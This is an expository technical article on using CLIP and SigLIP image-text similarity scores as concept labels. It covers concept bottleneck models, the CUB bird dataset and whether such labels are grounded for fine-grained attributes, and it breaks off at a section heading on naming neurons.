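# CLIP image-text embeddings as a source of concept labels, and how reliable they are for fine-grained concepts

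## What CLIP learns and what it means to ground a concept in it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. Each network turns its input into a vector, and training moves the vector of an image closer to the vector of its caption. Anyone can then compare a photograph with any word or phrase, such as "dog" or "red wing", by measuring how close their vectors are. Researchers use this comparison to get concept labels (statements about what an image contains) without having people write them.

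The comparison works well for whole objects. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, reported that CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples. Whether the comparison also works for the colour of a wing or the shape of a bill is much less settled.

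People want concept labels from CLIP mainly because human labels are expensive. A radiologist has to grade every x-ray, or a crowdworker has to answer a list of questions about every bird, and adding a concept later means going through all the images again. With CLIP, a new concept takes one more line of text. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) describes researchers turning to CLIP as "a free source of concepts" for this reason, but adds that these concepts may not reflect what is in the image.

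### Two encoders and one space

Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. They first trained a network to predict the caption of each image word by word, but it learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that predicted only which words occurred. They then switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its whole caption, which was four times more efficient than the baseline. CLIP therefore only has to distinguish the right caption from the others in the batch, which it can do without accounting for every word.

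CLIP's image encoder turns an image into a list of features, and a learned linear map projects those features into the shared space. The text encoder and a second linear map do the same for the text. CLIP then divides each vector by its length, which gives unit vectors $\mathbf{x}$ for the image and $\mathbf{y}$ for the text. Their cosine similarity is therefore their dot product, $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}$, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. When the text is the name of a concept, this number is the concept score.

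CLIP gives the whole image one vector, even when the phrase refers to only a small part of it. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compare 70 image encoders in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* and warn that pooling an image into a single vector can discard fine detail that the vectors of its individual patches still hold.

### The contrastive loss

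Take a batch of $N$ matching pairs. CLIP computes all $N \times N$ cosines, multiplies them by a number $s$, the logit scale, and treats each row and each column of the resulting table as a multiple-choice question. The loss is

$$
L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s\,\mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}\right]
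$$

The left-hand term measures how well the model picks out which of the $N$ captions goes with image $i$, and the right-hand term measures how well it picks out which of the $N$ images goes with caption $i$. Both are cross-entropy losses over a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to one. The scale $s$ is the inverse of a temperature $\tau$. Radford and colleagues started $\tau$ at 0.07, which makes $s$ about 14, and let it change during training. They capped $s$ at 100 because larger values made training unstable. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so the model had to distinguish each image's caption from 32,767 others.

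A high logit scale can turn a small difference in cosine similarity into a confident-looking probability. Suppose a photograph of a bird has a cosine of 0.28 with "a bird with a red wing" and 0.25 with "a bird with a brown wing". At a logit scale of 100, the scores become 28 and 25. The softmax depends only on their difference, and $e^3$ is about 20, so the probabilities are about 20/21 and 1/21, or roughly 95% and 5%. At the starting scale of about 14, the same cosines would give about 61% and 39%.

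If a third caption, "a red-winged blackbird", is added with a cosine of 0.30, it takes about 88% of the probability. "A bird with a red wing" drops from 95% to 12%, although the wing and its score haven't changed. If the picture instead shows a car, and the original two captions have cosines of 0.13 and 0.10, the softmax still gives the red wing 95%, because the probabilities must sum to 1 even when no caption fits the picture.

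All of this follows from the loss, which would not change if the same constant were added to every cosine in the table, because the top and bottom of each fraction would be multiplied by the same factor. Nothing in training therefore pushes the scores of true descriptions above 0.2 or any other particular value, or gives "red wing" and "hooked bill" the same cut-off. A researcher who wants a yes or no for "red wing" has to get the threshold from somewhere else. Training does push the model to score the right caption above the wrong ones for a given image, and the right image above the wrong ones for a given caption. Accordingly, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) state their requirements for correct matching as inequalities between scores in *Is CLIP ideal?*, a study of what this geometry can represent.

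### The sigmoid loss and the encoders now in use

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the multiple-choice question with many separate yes-or-no questions. Their model, SigLIP, takes every image-text combination in the batch by itself and classifies it as a match or a non-match:

$$
L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j+b)\big)
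$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other combination, $t$ serves as the logit scale, and $b$ is a learned bias. Almost all combinations are non-matches, so Zhai and colleagues start $t$ at 10 and $b$ at −10. A pair with a cosine of zero then begins with a match probability of about 1 in 22,000, close to the true rate of 1 in 32,768 in a batch of CLIP's size. The practical advantage was lower memory use, because each term of the sum can be computed without the rest of the table. Four TPU chips could hold a batch of 4,096 pairs with the sigmoid loss, compared with 2,048 for a similar softmax model. The sigmoid loss was also more accurate at batch sizes below about 16,000, and the gap closed as batches grew.

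The bias gives SigLIP a meaningful threshold, which the softmax loss lacks. The match probability passes one half where the cosine equals $-b/t$. However, a match means that the text came with the image, which is a stricter condition than the concept being visible in it. If two photographs in a batch both show red-winged birds, training counts the caption of one as a non-match for the other, however well it fits. Zhai and colleagues call the assumption behind this noisy and imperfect. SigLIP can therefore give "red wing" a low match probability even when a red wing is in plain view. In practice, the absolute value often goes unused. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) notes that SigLIP yields binary match probabilities and no normalised distribution over classes. According to *BiCLIP* (2026), users who want to classify an image typically apply a softmax to SigLIP's scores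 over the candidate classes, which turns them back into a ranking.

Two-encoder models of this kind are still the standard in late 2026. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026), which extends Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2 to video and sound, calls contrastive training on noisy web pairs the dominant paradigm for transferable visual representations. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sigmoid loss and adds several others. During training, a text decoder learns to write captions, predict bounding boxes for described regions, and describe given boxes. In the last fifth of training, the image encoder also learns to match, from a partial or masked view, the features that a slowly updated copy of itself computes from the full image. These additions are meant to help the model better represent where things are, which the contrastive losses alone do not require.

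Tschannen and colleagues compare image encoders of the same shape (ViT-B/16) on classifying ImageNet images, 224 pixels wide, from class names alone. They list accuracies of 68.3% for OpenAI's CLIP, 76.2% for SigLIP and 78.2% for SigLIP 2. Their table also covers similar open-weight models: OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP, EVA-CLIP and DFN. These figures measure how well an encoder names objects, so they are weak evidence of how well it recognises wing colours.

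The newest encoder is not always the best for concept work. *Hide and Seek* (2026), a method for explaining black-box models through concepts, tested four encoders, each at its own best setting. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, SigLIP scored 0.63 on the paper's performance measure, the more recent Perception Encoder 0.57 and CLIP 0.41. On COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday scenes, CLIP scored slightly higher than SigLIP, 0.33 to 0.32. Current image-text models also still struggle to match text to image patches, according to *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes this as a fundamental capability and introduces encoders designed to improve it.

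### Concept bottleneck models

Much of the evidence on concept labels comes from one type of classifier, the concept bottleneck model (CBM). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) defines it as two functions. The first, $g$, maps an image $x$ to values for $k$ named concepts, such as "bone spurs" or "black wing", and the second, $f$, maps those values to the final class. The prediction is $f(g(x))$, so $f$ receives information about the image only through the concept values.

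This design is meant to let people inspect and change the intermediate concept values. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can overwrite that value, and the model recomputes the grade of arthritis. This only makes sense if the value for "bone spurs" represents bone spurs. Koh and colleagues therefore report both task accuracy (how often the class is right) and concept accuracy (how well the predicted concepts match the human labels).

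There are three ways to train the two stages. Independent training fits $g$ on images with concept labels and $f$ on the human concept labels. Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ on the outputs of $g$, including its mistakes. Joint training fits both at once on the class loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss, which leaves the model some freedom to change what a concept represents if that helps classification. On bird photographs, with $\lambda$ at 0.01, the joint model got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network without concepts. It got only about 3% of the concept labels wrong.

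All of these versions need human concept labels for training. A CLIP-based CBM avoids them by replacing $g$ with concept scores. The $j$-th score is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the image and of concept $j$'s name. Only $f$ is trained, using just class labels.

### The CUB birds

The photographs in that experiment come from Caltech-UCSD Birds, or CUB, the usual test bed for this line of work. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gathered 11,788 images of 200 species from Flickr. Some of the species, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers. For each image a crowdworker answered 28 questions, one per group of attributes. The possible answers, such as the 15 choices for belly colour, make up 312 binary attributes. Most of these describe the colour, pattern or shape of one part of the bird,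 so CUB tests fine-grained concepts. Five workers per image also marked the positions of 15 body parts, which lets a researcher check where in the image a score comes from. The attribute labels took about 330,000 answers, although the dataset is small by present standards.

Caltech warns on the dataset's web page that the images overlap with ImageNet, and advises caution with any network trained on Flickr images. CLIP was trained on image-text pairs from the open web, so the warning plausibly applies to it too.

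Most studies of CBMs use a processed version of the workers' labels for the 312 attributes. One person labelled each image, and what one worker called a red belly another called rufous. To reduce this inconsistency, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species: if more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wing", every crow gets it. They then dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species retained, which left 112. This made the concepts easier to learn, but it also removed the attributes that distinguish a few species from the rest, so results on the 112 provide little evidence about rare attributes.

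The vote replaces per-image labels, which record what one worker saw in one photograph, with species labels, which record what is typical of the species. A species label is the same for every bird of that species, including one whose wings are hidden behind a branch and a female whose plumage differs from the male's. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the two kinds of label agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs, partly because the per-image labels contain errors. A model that predicts 97% of species labels correctly must therefore infer some of them from something other than the attribute in view.

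### Three questions about grounding

A concept score is grounded when it depends on the visible evidence for the concept. Saralajew and colleagues use the judgement of a person looking at the picture as the standard, so a score for "curved beak" should come from what that person would recognise as a curved beak. A score that comes from general cues to the species is not grounded, even if it is usually correct. This definition combines three questions, which can have different answers for the same score.

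A CLIP score may consistently follow one visual property while the word attached to it describes another. If the score for "red belly" is high for rufous birds and low for scarlet ones, the score does reflect something in the images, but the label is wrong. A researcher can check whether the word is right by comparing it with human labels or with rival words.

One test of grounding is whether a concept's score rises when the concept is present. Comparing cardinals with crows cannot show this for colour, because the birds differ in many other ways. Kazmierczak and colleagues control for such differences by comparing three groups of images: one class with the concept visible, the same class with the concept out of view, and another class that never has the concept. If the score separates the two classes but not the two groups within the first class, it depends on the class rather than the concept.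 They call the resulting error concept hallucination, in which context suggests a concept that is not there. Species labels cannot be used for this test because they are the same for every image of a species.

A concept score can be accurate even if it depends on the wrong part of the image. If every species with a red wing in some collection also has a black head, for example, a score for "red wing" could rise and fall correctly across the collection while depending only on the head. The 15 body parts marked in CUB make it possible to test for this. One test computes a score for each region and checks whether the highest score falls on the part that the concept names. Another covers that part and checks whether the score drops.

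How much it matters that a score relies on the wrong part of the image depends on the use. A score that identifies red-winged birds by their heads may be good enough for sorting a photo archive, but in a CBM it undermines the correction that the model is supposed to allow. As Saralajew and colleagues point out, if the score for "curved beak" tracks the species, then $f$ learns to use it as evidence about the species, and a person who corrects the value after looking at the beak gives $f$ a number with a different meaning from the one it learned.

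## From a list of words to concept scores

CLIP can score an image against any phrase, but researchers have to supply the phrases. Before training a classifier, they write, look up or generate a concept vocabulary, and the classifier cannot use a concept missing from that list. They then trim the list, turn each phrase into a vector and compute its score for every image.

### Where the phrases come from

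An expert can write the list. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, classified skin lesions with only eight concepts from a dermatology dataset, such as "blue-whitish veil". The CUB attributes are also an expert list, and each combines a part, a property and a value, as in "has wing color: blue". A researcher can rewrite this entry as "a bird with a blue wing" and fill the same template with every other part and colour. This method covers fine-grained attributes thoroughly, but it also produces phrases that people probably rarely write in captions.

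For common objects, the concepts can come from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday facts, instead of an expert. Yuksekgonul and colleagues looked up each class and kept the terms linked to it by five relations: "has a", "is a", "part of", "has property" and "made of". A cat, for example, has whiskers and sharp claws. This gave 206 concepts for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 527 for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100.

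ConceptNet fails on bird species. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had to split long class names into single words to get any results from the graph. On the bird dataset CUB, their classifier reached 2.19% accuracy with ConceptNet phrases and 74.31% with phrases from the language model GPT-3. They attribute the low accuracy to names such as "Groove billed Ani", for which ConceptNet has nothing. On their four other datasets, the gap was about 1.5 percentage points or less.

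Most later vocabularies come from a language model. For each class, Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. For the birds, they asked only for features. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, collected 500 sentences per class from GPT-3 for their method, LaBo, and used a smaller language model to cut them into short concepts. They had to adapt some prompts because the class names were ambiguous. When asked about the flower "bird of paradise", for example, GPT-3 described birds.

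GPT-3 wrote these lists without seeing the photographs, so they describe what is typical of a class, including things a given picture may not show. The lists also vary from run to run. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated their ImageNet vocabulary a second time, accuracy hardly changed (71.89% against an average of 71.95%), but the concepts and weights behind individual predictions could differ considerably.

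Concept words can also come from image captions or from scene graphs, which list the objects in a picture with their attributes and relations. These words reflect what people mention about pictures in general, and collecting them does not require a list of classes.

### Trimming the list

Oikarinen and colleagues pass their raw list through five filters. Their CIFAR-10 vocabulary began with 177 phrases, and the filters removed 35 of them:

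| Filter | A phrase goes if | Examples removed | Phrases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Class names | its text similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85 | "a cat", "animal", "truck driver" | 164 |
| Duplicates | its text similarity to a phrase already kept exceeds 0.9 | "the ocean", "large, bulging eyes" | 154 |
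| Visibility | its five highest CLIP scores average below 0.25 | "legs", "long legs", "passengers" | 147 |
| Reproducibility | the trained model cannot reproduce CLIP's scores for it closely enough | "a wheel", "a bed" | 142 |

The visibility filter is meant to drop concepts that are absent from the images, and it does this by removing phrases to which CLIP doesn't give high scores. CLIP may give low scores to something in plain view, especially in images as small as those in CIFAR-10. For example, the filter removed "legs" even though CIFAR-10 contains horses, deer, dogs and cats. The cut-off also depends on judgement. Oikarinen and colleagues set it by trial and error at 0.25 for the two CIFAR datasets, 0.26 for CUB, and 0.28 for ImageNet and Places365, a set of scenes.

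The duplicate filter may also remove details that fine-grained work needs. It removed "large, bulging eyes" because the list already had "large eyes", although "bulging" might distinguish two species.

Filtering out class names is harder with birds, because many names contain an attribute. "A red head" remains in the CUB vocabulary after filtering, as evidence for the Red-headed Woodpecker. CLIP could plausibly score the phrase highly because it recognises a species with those words in its name. LaBo deletes class-name words from each concept, but this does not help when the attribute appears in a phrase of its own.

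The filters are there to improve the explanations rather than accuracy. Without any of them, the CIFAR-10 model scored 86.56%, compared with 86.26% with all five, but its explanations were worse. The three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car", and "a bed" had a small positive weight.

LaBo goes further and selects a fixed number of phrases per class by an explicit criterion. Let $S_y$ be the candidates for class $y$ and $C_y$ the phrases chosen from them. LaBo looks for the $C_y$ that maximises

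$$
F(C_y)=\alpha\sum_{c\in C_y}D(c)+\beta\sum_{c_1\in S_y}\max_{c_2\in C_y}\cos(\mathbf{t}_{c_1},\mathbf{t}_{c_2})
$$

where $\mathbf{t}_c$ is CLIP's text vector for phrase $c$. The right-hand term rewards coverage: every candidate should have a close relative among the chosen phrases. The left-hand term rewards phrases whose scores differ between classes. To compute $D(c)$, LaBo averages the phrase's CLIP score over the training images of each class and divides by the sum of these averages, which gives shares $p(y'|c)$ that add up to one. Then

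$$
D(c)=\sum_{y'}p(y'|c)\log p(y'|c)
$$

This is the negative entropy of the shares. It is lowest when all classes have equal shares and rises as the shares concentrate in a few classes. A greedy algorithm adds one phrase at a time, and the form of $F$ guarantees that its result is within a constant factor of the best possible one.

CLIP's scores lie close together, so the shares do too. Suppose a phrase averages 0.30 for one bird species and 0.20 for each of the other 199. The first species gets a share of 0.75%, and each of the others gets 0.50%. That difference is enough to rank phrases, but the ranking doesn't show why a phrase scores higher for one species. A phrase that CLIP associates with a species for the wrong reason can rank just as high as one that describes a visible mark.

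### Text vectors as concept directions

Yuksekgonul and colleagues start from a finished image model with features $f(x)$ and give each concept $i$ a direction $\mathbf{c}_i$ in the space of those features. The concept's score is the coefficient of the projection onto that direction:

$$
s_i(x)=\frac{f(x)\cdot\mathbf{c}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{c}_i\rVert^2}
$$

A post-hoc CBM can get $\mathbf{c}_i$ from examples. For the concept "stripes", for instance, a linear classifier is trained on 50 pairs of images with and without stripes, and $\mathbf{c}_i$ is the vector perpendicular to its boundary. If the image model is CLIP's own encoder, the text vector of "stripes" can be used instead, with no examples. When the image and text vectors both have unit length, the formula reduces to their cosine similarity. A sparse linear classifier, in which most weights are zero, then turns the concept scores into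 a class.

On CIFAR-100, with CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, text directions for the 527 ConceptNet phrases gave 60.0% accuracy, and directions learned from examples of 170 concepts gave 52.0%. A linear classifier on the image features reached 70.1%. The text version used about three times as many concepts, so the comparison does not show that text directions would be better with the same number of concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also warned that CLIP is less reliable for granular or specialised concepts, such as "blue-whitish veil". To recover the lost accuracy, they proposed a hybrid model that adds a correction computed directly from $f(x)$. It reached 69.1%, but the concepts do not explain the correction.

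LaBo uses the same dot products and differs in how it weights them. With $\mathbf{x}$ as the image vector, its prediction is

$$
\hat{y}=\arg\max_y\sum_{c}\sigma(W)_{y,c}\;\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{t}_c
$$

Here $\sigma$ is a softmax over the weight matrix $W$. Yang and colleagues say it runs over the concepts, but their formula sums over the classes. Every weight is positive either way, so a high score for "a red head" can only raise the scores of red-headed species and cannot directly lower the score of a yellow one. Training starts with larger weights between each class and the phrases that GPT-3 wrote for it.

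This starting point probably explains why LaBo outperforms a linear classifier on the image vectors when there is very little training data. With CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder and one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy over eleven datasets, and the linear classifier averaged 51.7%. With all the training images, LaBo averaged 85.7% and the linear classifier 87.4%.

### Bringing other image models into CLIP's space

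If a model, such as a bird classifier, was never trained with text, text vectors have no meaning in its feature space. Two designs fit a linear map so that the model can still be explained in words.

The label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues fits a map for a fixed vocabulary. CLIP first scores all $N$ training images against all $M$ phrases, which gives a table $P$ with entries $P_{ij}=\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{t}_j$. The other model, called the backbone, supplies features $f(x)$, and a matrix $W_c$ turns them into $M$ outputs, one for each phrase. Let $q_j$ be the list of values that output $j$ takes over the training images, and $P_{:,j}$ the list of CLIP's scores for phrase $j$. Training adjusts $W_c$ to minimise

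$$
L(W_c)=-\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\bar q_j^{\,3}\cdot\bar P_{:,j}^{\,3}}{\lVert\bar q_j^{\,3}\rVert\,\lVert\bar P_{:,j}^{\,3}\rVert}
$$

The bar means that each list has been shifted and scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cube applies to each entry. Cubing makes the strongest examples dominate, since an image three standard deviations above the mean in both lists adds 729 times as much to the numerator as an image one standard deviation above in both. CLIP's scores have no common zero point, but this doesn't matter after the shift and scaling, because the loss compares images with each other under one phrase at a time. However, all the concept information comes from CLIP's table, so mistakes in the table carry over to the outputs.

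Text2Concept fits its map to whole vectors instead of scores. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, pass the ImageNet training images through both models and solve a least-squares problem:

$$
\min_{W,b}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W^{\top}f(x_i)+b-f_{\text{CLIP}}(x_i)\rVert^2
$$

The score for a phrase is then the cosine similarity between $W^{\top}f(x)+b$ and the phrase's text vector, averaged over several wordings such as "a photo of…". Scoring a new phrase requires no further training, whereas adding one to the label-free CBM would require fitting a new output.

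In one demonstration, Moayeri and colleagues ranked ImageNet classes by their similarity to "red food". American lobster ranked near the top, and within that class the uncooked lobsters had the lowest scores. The comparison within one class is encouraging because it holds the type of object fixed, but it uses only a handful of selected pictures. They also report that some image models did better than CLIP after the mapping, particularly at recognising colours.

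The concept scores also did fairly well against human labels. In *Text2Concept*, a shorter workshop version of the same work, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues mapped a ResNet-50 into the space of CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder and scored the images of RIVAL10, a dataset with 28 labelled attributes. They measured concept accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it. Chance is 0.5, and the attributes averaged about 0.8, so the scores ranked the wrong image higher about one time in five. A linear classifier on the 28 scores still got 93.8% of the classes right, compared with 94.5% for one given the true attribute labels.

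### One bird through the label-free CBM

This example uses a photograph of a Red-headed Woodpecker and the phrases "a red head", "a rosy breast" and "a white stripe on the wings". It follows the steps of the label-free CBM, but the numbers are invented.

The training loss uses CLIP's scores. Suppose the scores for "a red head" average 0.24 over the CUB training images, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A training image that scores 0.30 is three standard deviations above the mean, so the loss pushes the output for "a red head" to be high for that image.

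At test time the new photograph goes only through the backbone and $W_c$. The output for "a red head" is 1.30. If this output has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.40 on the training images, the standardised score is (1.30 − 0.10)/0.40 = 3.0. The same calculation gives −1.0 for "a rosy breast" and 0.5 for "a white stripe on the wings". The final layer multiplies each score by a weight for each species and adds the products:

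| Phrase | Score | Woodpecker weight | Contribution | Purple Finch weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a red head | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| a rosy breast | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| a white stripe on the wings | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Class score** | | | **3.0** | | **1.1** |

If these were the only two species, a softmax would give the woodpecker a probability of about 87%. The low score for "a rosy breast" counts in the woodpecker's favour because the score and its weight are both negative, so their product is positive. Oikarinen and colleagues show a real prediction with this pattern, in which "a red head" contributed most to recognising a Red-headed Woodpecker and the absence of "a rosy breast" made the model more confident.

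A person who looked at the bird and saw a rosy breast could change that concept's score from −1.0 to 2.0. The woodpecker's score would then drop to 1.5, the finch's would rise to 3.2, and the prediction would change. The arithmetic after the concept scores is easy to follow, but it doesn't show how the backbone arrived at 1.30 for "a red head", or whether the bird's head affected that score.

The full model for CUB has 211 concepts, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per species. It reaches 74.3% accuracy, close to the 76.0% of the same ResNet-18 backbone with an equally sparse final layer and no concepts.

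### Explaining CLIP's own predictions

All the classifiers so far learn their final weights from class labels. CLIP can also classify from class names alone, by choosing the name whose text vector is closest to the image vector. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, break this similarity into concepts with a method called EZPC. A matrix $A$ with one column per concept maps both the image vector $\mathbf{x}$ and the class-name vector $\mathbf{t}_k$ into concept scores, and the class score is

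$$
(\mathbf{x}A)\cdot(\mathbf{t}_kA)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\mathbf{x}A)_j\,(\mathbf{t}_kA)_j
$$

Term $j$, the contribution of concept $j$, is large when both the photograph and the class name score highly on the concept, so every explanation depends partly on the class name. In one example, the top concepts for pictures of the sea included "a hammock", although no hammock was visible.

Using the concepts' text vectors as $A$ fails. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 1.3% on the classes used for fitting and zero on the others. The sum matches CLIP's own similarity, up to scale, if $AA^{\top}$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which requires concept directions that spread evenly through the space. CLIP's text vectors are bunched together, with an average cosine of 0.69 between different concepts.

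EZPC therefore starts from the text vectors and adjusts them. One part of its loss penalises squared distance from the original vectors. The other, with weight $\lambda$, penalises differences between the class probabilities from the sum and those from CLIP. With CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, EZPC kept nearly all of CLIP's accuracy on CUB, scoring 46.5% against CLIP's 47.4%. Both figures are harmonic means of the accuracy on species used for fitting and the accuracy on held-out species.

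The columns of $A$ keep their old names after this adjustment, but it is doubtful that the names still fit. On ImageNet100, the average cosine between a learned direction and its original text vector is 0.65, which Ozdemir and colleagues take as a sign that the meaning survives. But two different concepts had an average cosine of 0.69 before the adjustment, so 0.65 is not high for this space. Some explanations do look wrong. The top concepts for the cardinal include "a red crest on the head" and "a red head", but also "a pack of dholes" (wild dogs). Raising $\lambda$ brought accuracy closer to CLIP's but added more unrelated concepts to the explanations.

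Ozdemir and colleagues also removed the ten largest contributions from each prediction, which changed the predicted class in 16.9% of cases, compared with 1.4% for removing ten random concepts. This confirms that the large terms matter to the sum, but is little evidence that their names fit. A test on Indigo Buntings checks the names more directly. The strongest response to "a blue-gray body" fell on the bird in 96.7% of images, compared with 1.7% for "a red face". The test covers one species and uses the outline of the whole bird, so it doesn't show which body part the response fell on.

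A related approach rewrites the image vector as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses an algorithm that limits the number of non-zero weights, then takes those weights as the concept scores. Cosine similarity scores each phrase separately, so "a red head" and "a red crest" can both score highly. In the weighted sum, once one of them is included, adding the other does little to improve the fit. The result may be easier to read, but it can lose much of what separates similar species. In Ozdemir and colleagues' comparison on CUB, SpLiCE, an earlier method of this type, scored 7.0%, while CLIP scored 47.4% on the same measure.

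### Testing whether a vocabulary suits a dataset

A poor vocabulary is hard to detect from the finished classifier. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained CBMs with random strings of letters as concepts and still got over 85% on ImageNet100 when both stages were linear. They therefore propose a measure that researchers can compute before training. For image $i$ and concept $j$, they standardise the concept score, take the 100 highest-scoring concepts for the image, apply a softmax and compute the entropy:

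$$
a_{ij}=\frac{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{t}_j-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_{l}e^{a_{il}}},\qquad H_i=-\sum_{j}p_{ij}\ln p_{ij}
$$

$\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on the training data. The measure is the average of $H_i$ over all images. It reaches its maximum, $\ln 100\approx 4.605$, when all 100 concepts score the same, and falls when a few score much higher than the rest. Tapli and colleagues assume that a good explanation involves few concepts, so they consider lower values better.

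They compared a relevant vocabulary for each dataset with words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law and with random strings. The supplement to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* gives the values for several encoders, including SAIL, a 2025 model that aligns separately trained vision and language models:

| Dataset | Vocabulary | CLIP | SigLIP | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | relevant | 4.479 | 4.494 | 3.660 |
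| | Roman law | 4.480 | 4.534 | 4.504 |
| | random strings | 4.555 | 4.522 | 4.565 |
| CUB | relevant | 4.456 | 4.463 | 4.305 |
| | Roman law | 4.422 | 4.534 | 4.491 |
| | random strings | 4.542 | 4.491 | 4.553 |
| Places365 | relevant | 4.482 | 4.512 | 3.077 |
| | Roman law | 4.472 | 4.539 | 4.505 |
| | random strings | 4.557 | 4.600 | 4.566 |

The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally strong concepts that would give the same entropy. With SAIL on ImageNet100, it is about 39 for the relevant vocabulary and 90 for Roman law. With CLIP, it is about 88 for both. On CUB and Places365, CLIP's value is lower for Roman law than for the relevant vocabulary. The supplement's own table contradicts its claim of a clear separation across all datasets and models.

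Even CLIP's advantage for bird attributes over random strings (4.456 against 4.542) may be an artefact of list length, because the CUB vocabulary has 370 phrases and the random one has 2,500. The top 100 scores from 2,500 are all high, and so closer together than the top 100 from 370, which include middling scores. If every score were drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, the entropy would be about 4.42 for 370 concepts and 4.51 for 2,500, a difference about as large as the one in the table.

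The measure is also poorly suited in principle to fine-grained attributes. In CUB's scheme, a bird has a wing colour, a bill shape, a belly pattern and about two dozen other attributes. A vocabulary that describes the bird well should therefore produce many high scores, which raises the entropy and so worsens the result. This may be partly why even SAIL separates the vocabularies less clearly on CUB than on the other two datasets. Low entropy also shows only that a few concepts stand out, and these may be the wrong ones.

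Tapli and colleagues tried the measure as a filter on a list that was three-quarters CUB attributes and one-quarter random strings, removing the phrases whose removal lowered the entropy most. Random strings made up 17.9% of the phrases removed. This is not good evidence that the filter finds random strings, because removing phrases at random should give about 25% on average, their share of the list. Tapli and colleagues count the result as a success because random removal gave 13.7% in their test, but that figure is also below the expected 25%.

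The measure is therefore not a safe way to choose a vocabulary for CLIP. Computing it with SAIL does not solve the problem, because a phrase that stands out in SAIL's scores may not stand out in CLIP's. Tapli and colleagues advise assessing a vocabulary separately for each encoder. SAIL's clear separation also does not make it the better source of labels for a classifier. In Tapli and colleagues' CBMs on ImageNet100 with a ResNet-50 backbone, concept scores from SAIL led to 85.6% accuracy, compared with 89.2% for CLIP and 90.1% for SigLIP.

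## Using CLIP to name features found inside a network

Researchers can also look for features inside a trained network and use CLIP to name them. A feature here is anything whose strength varies from image to image, such as the output of one neuron or a direction in the space of image vectors. Researchers don't have to guess in advance which concepts matter, so the names can include concepts that an expert or a language model would have left out. However, they may give a real feature the wrong name.

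### Naming single neurons

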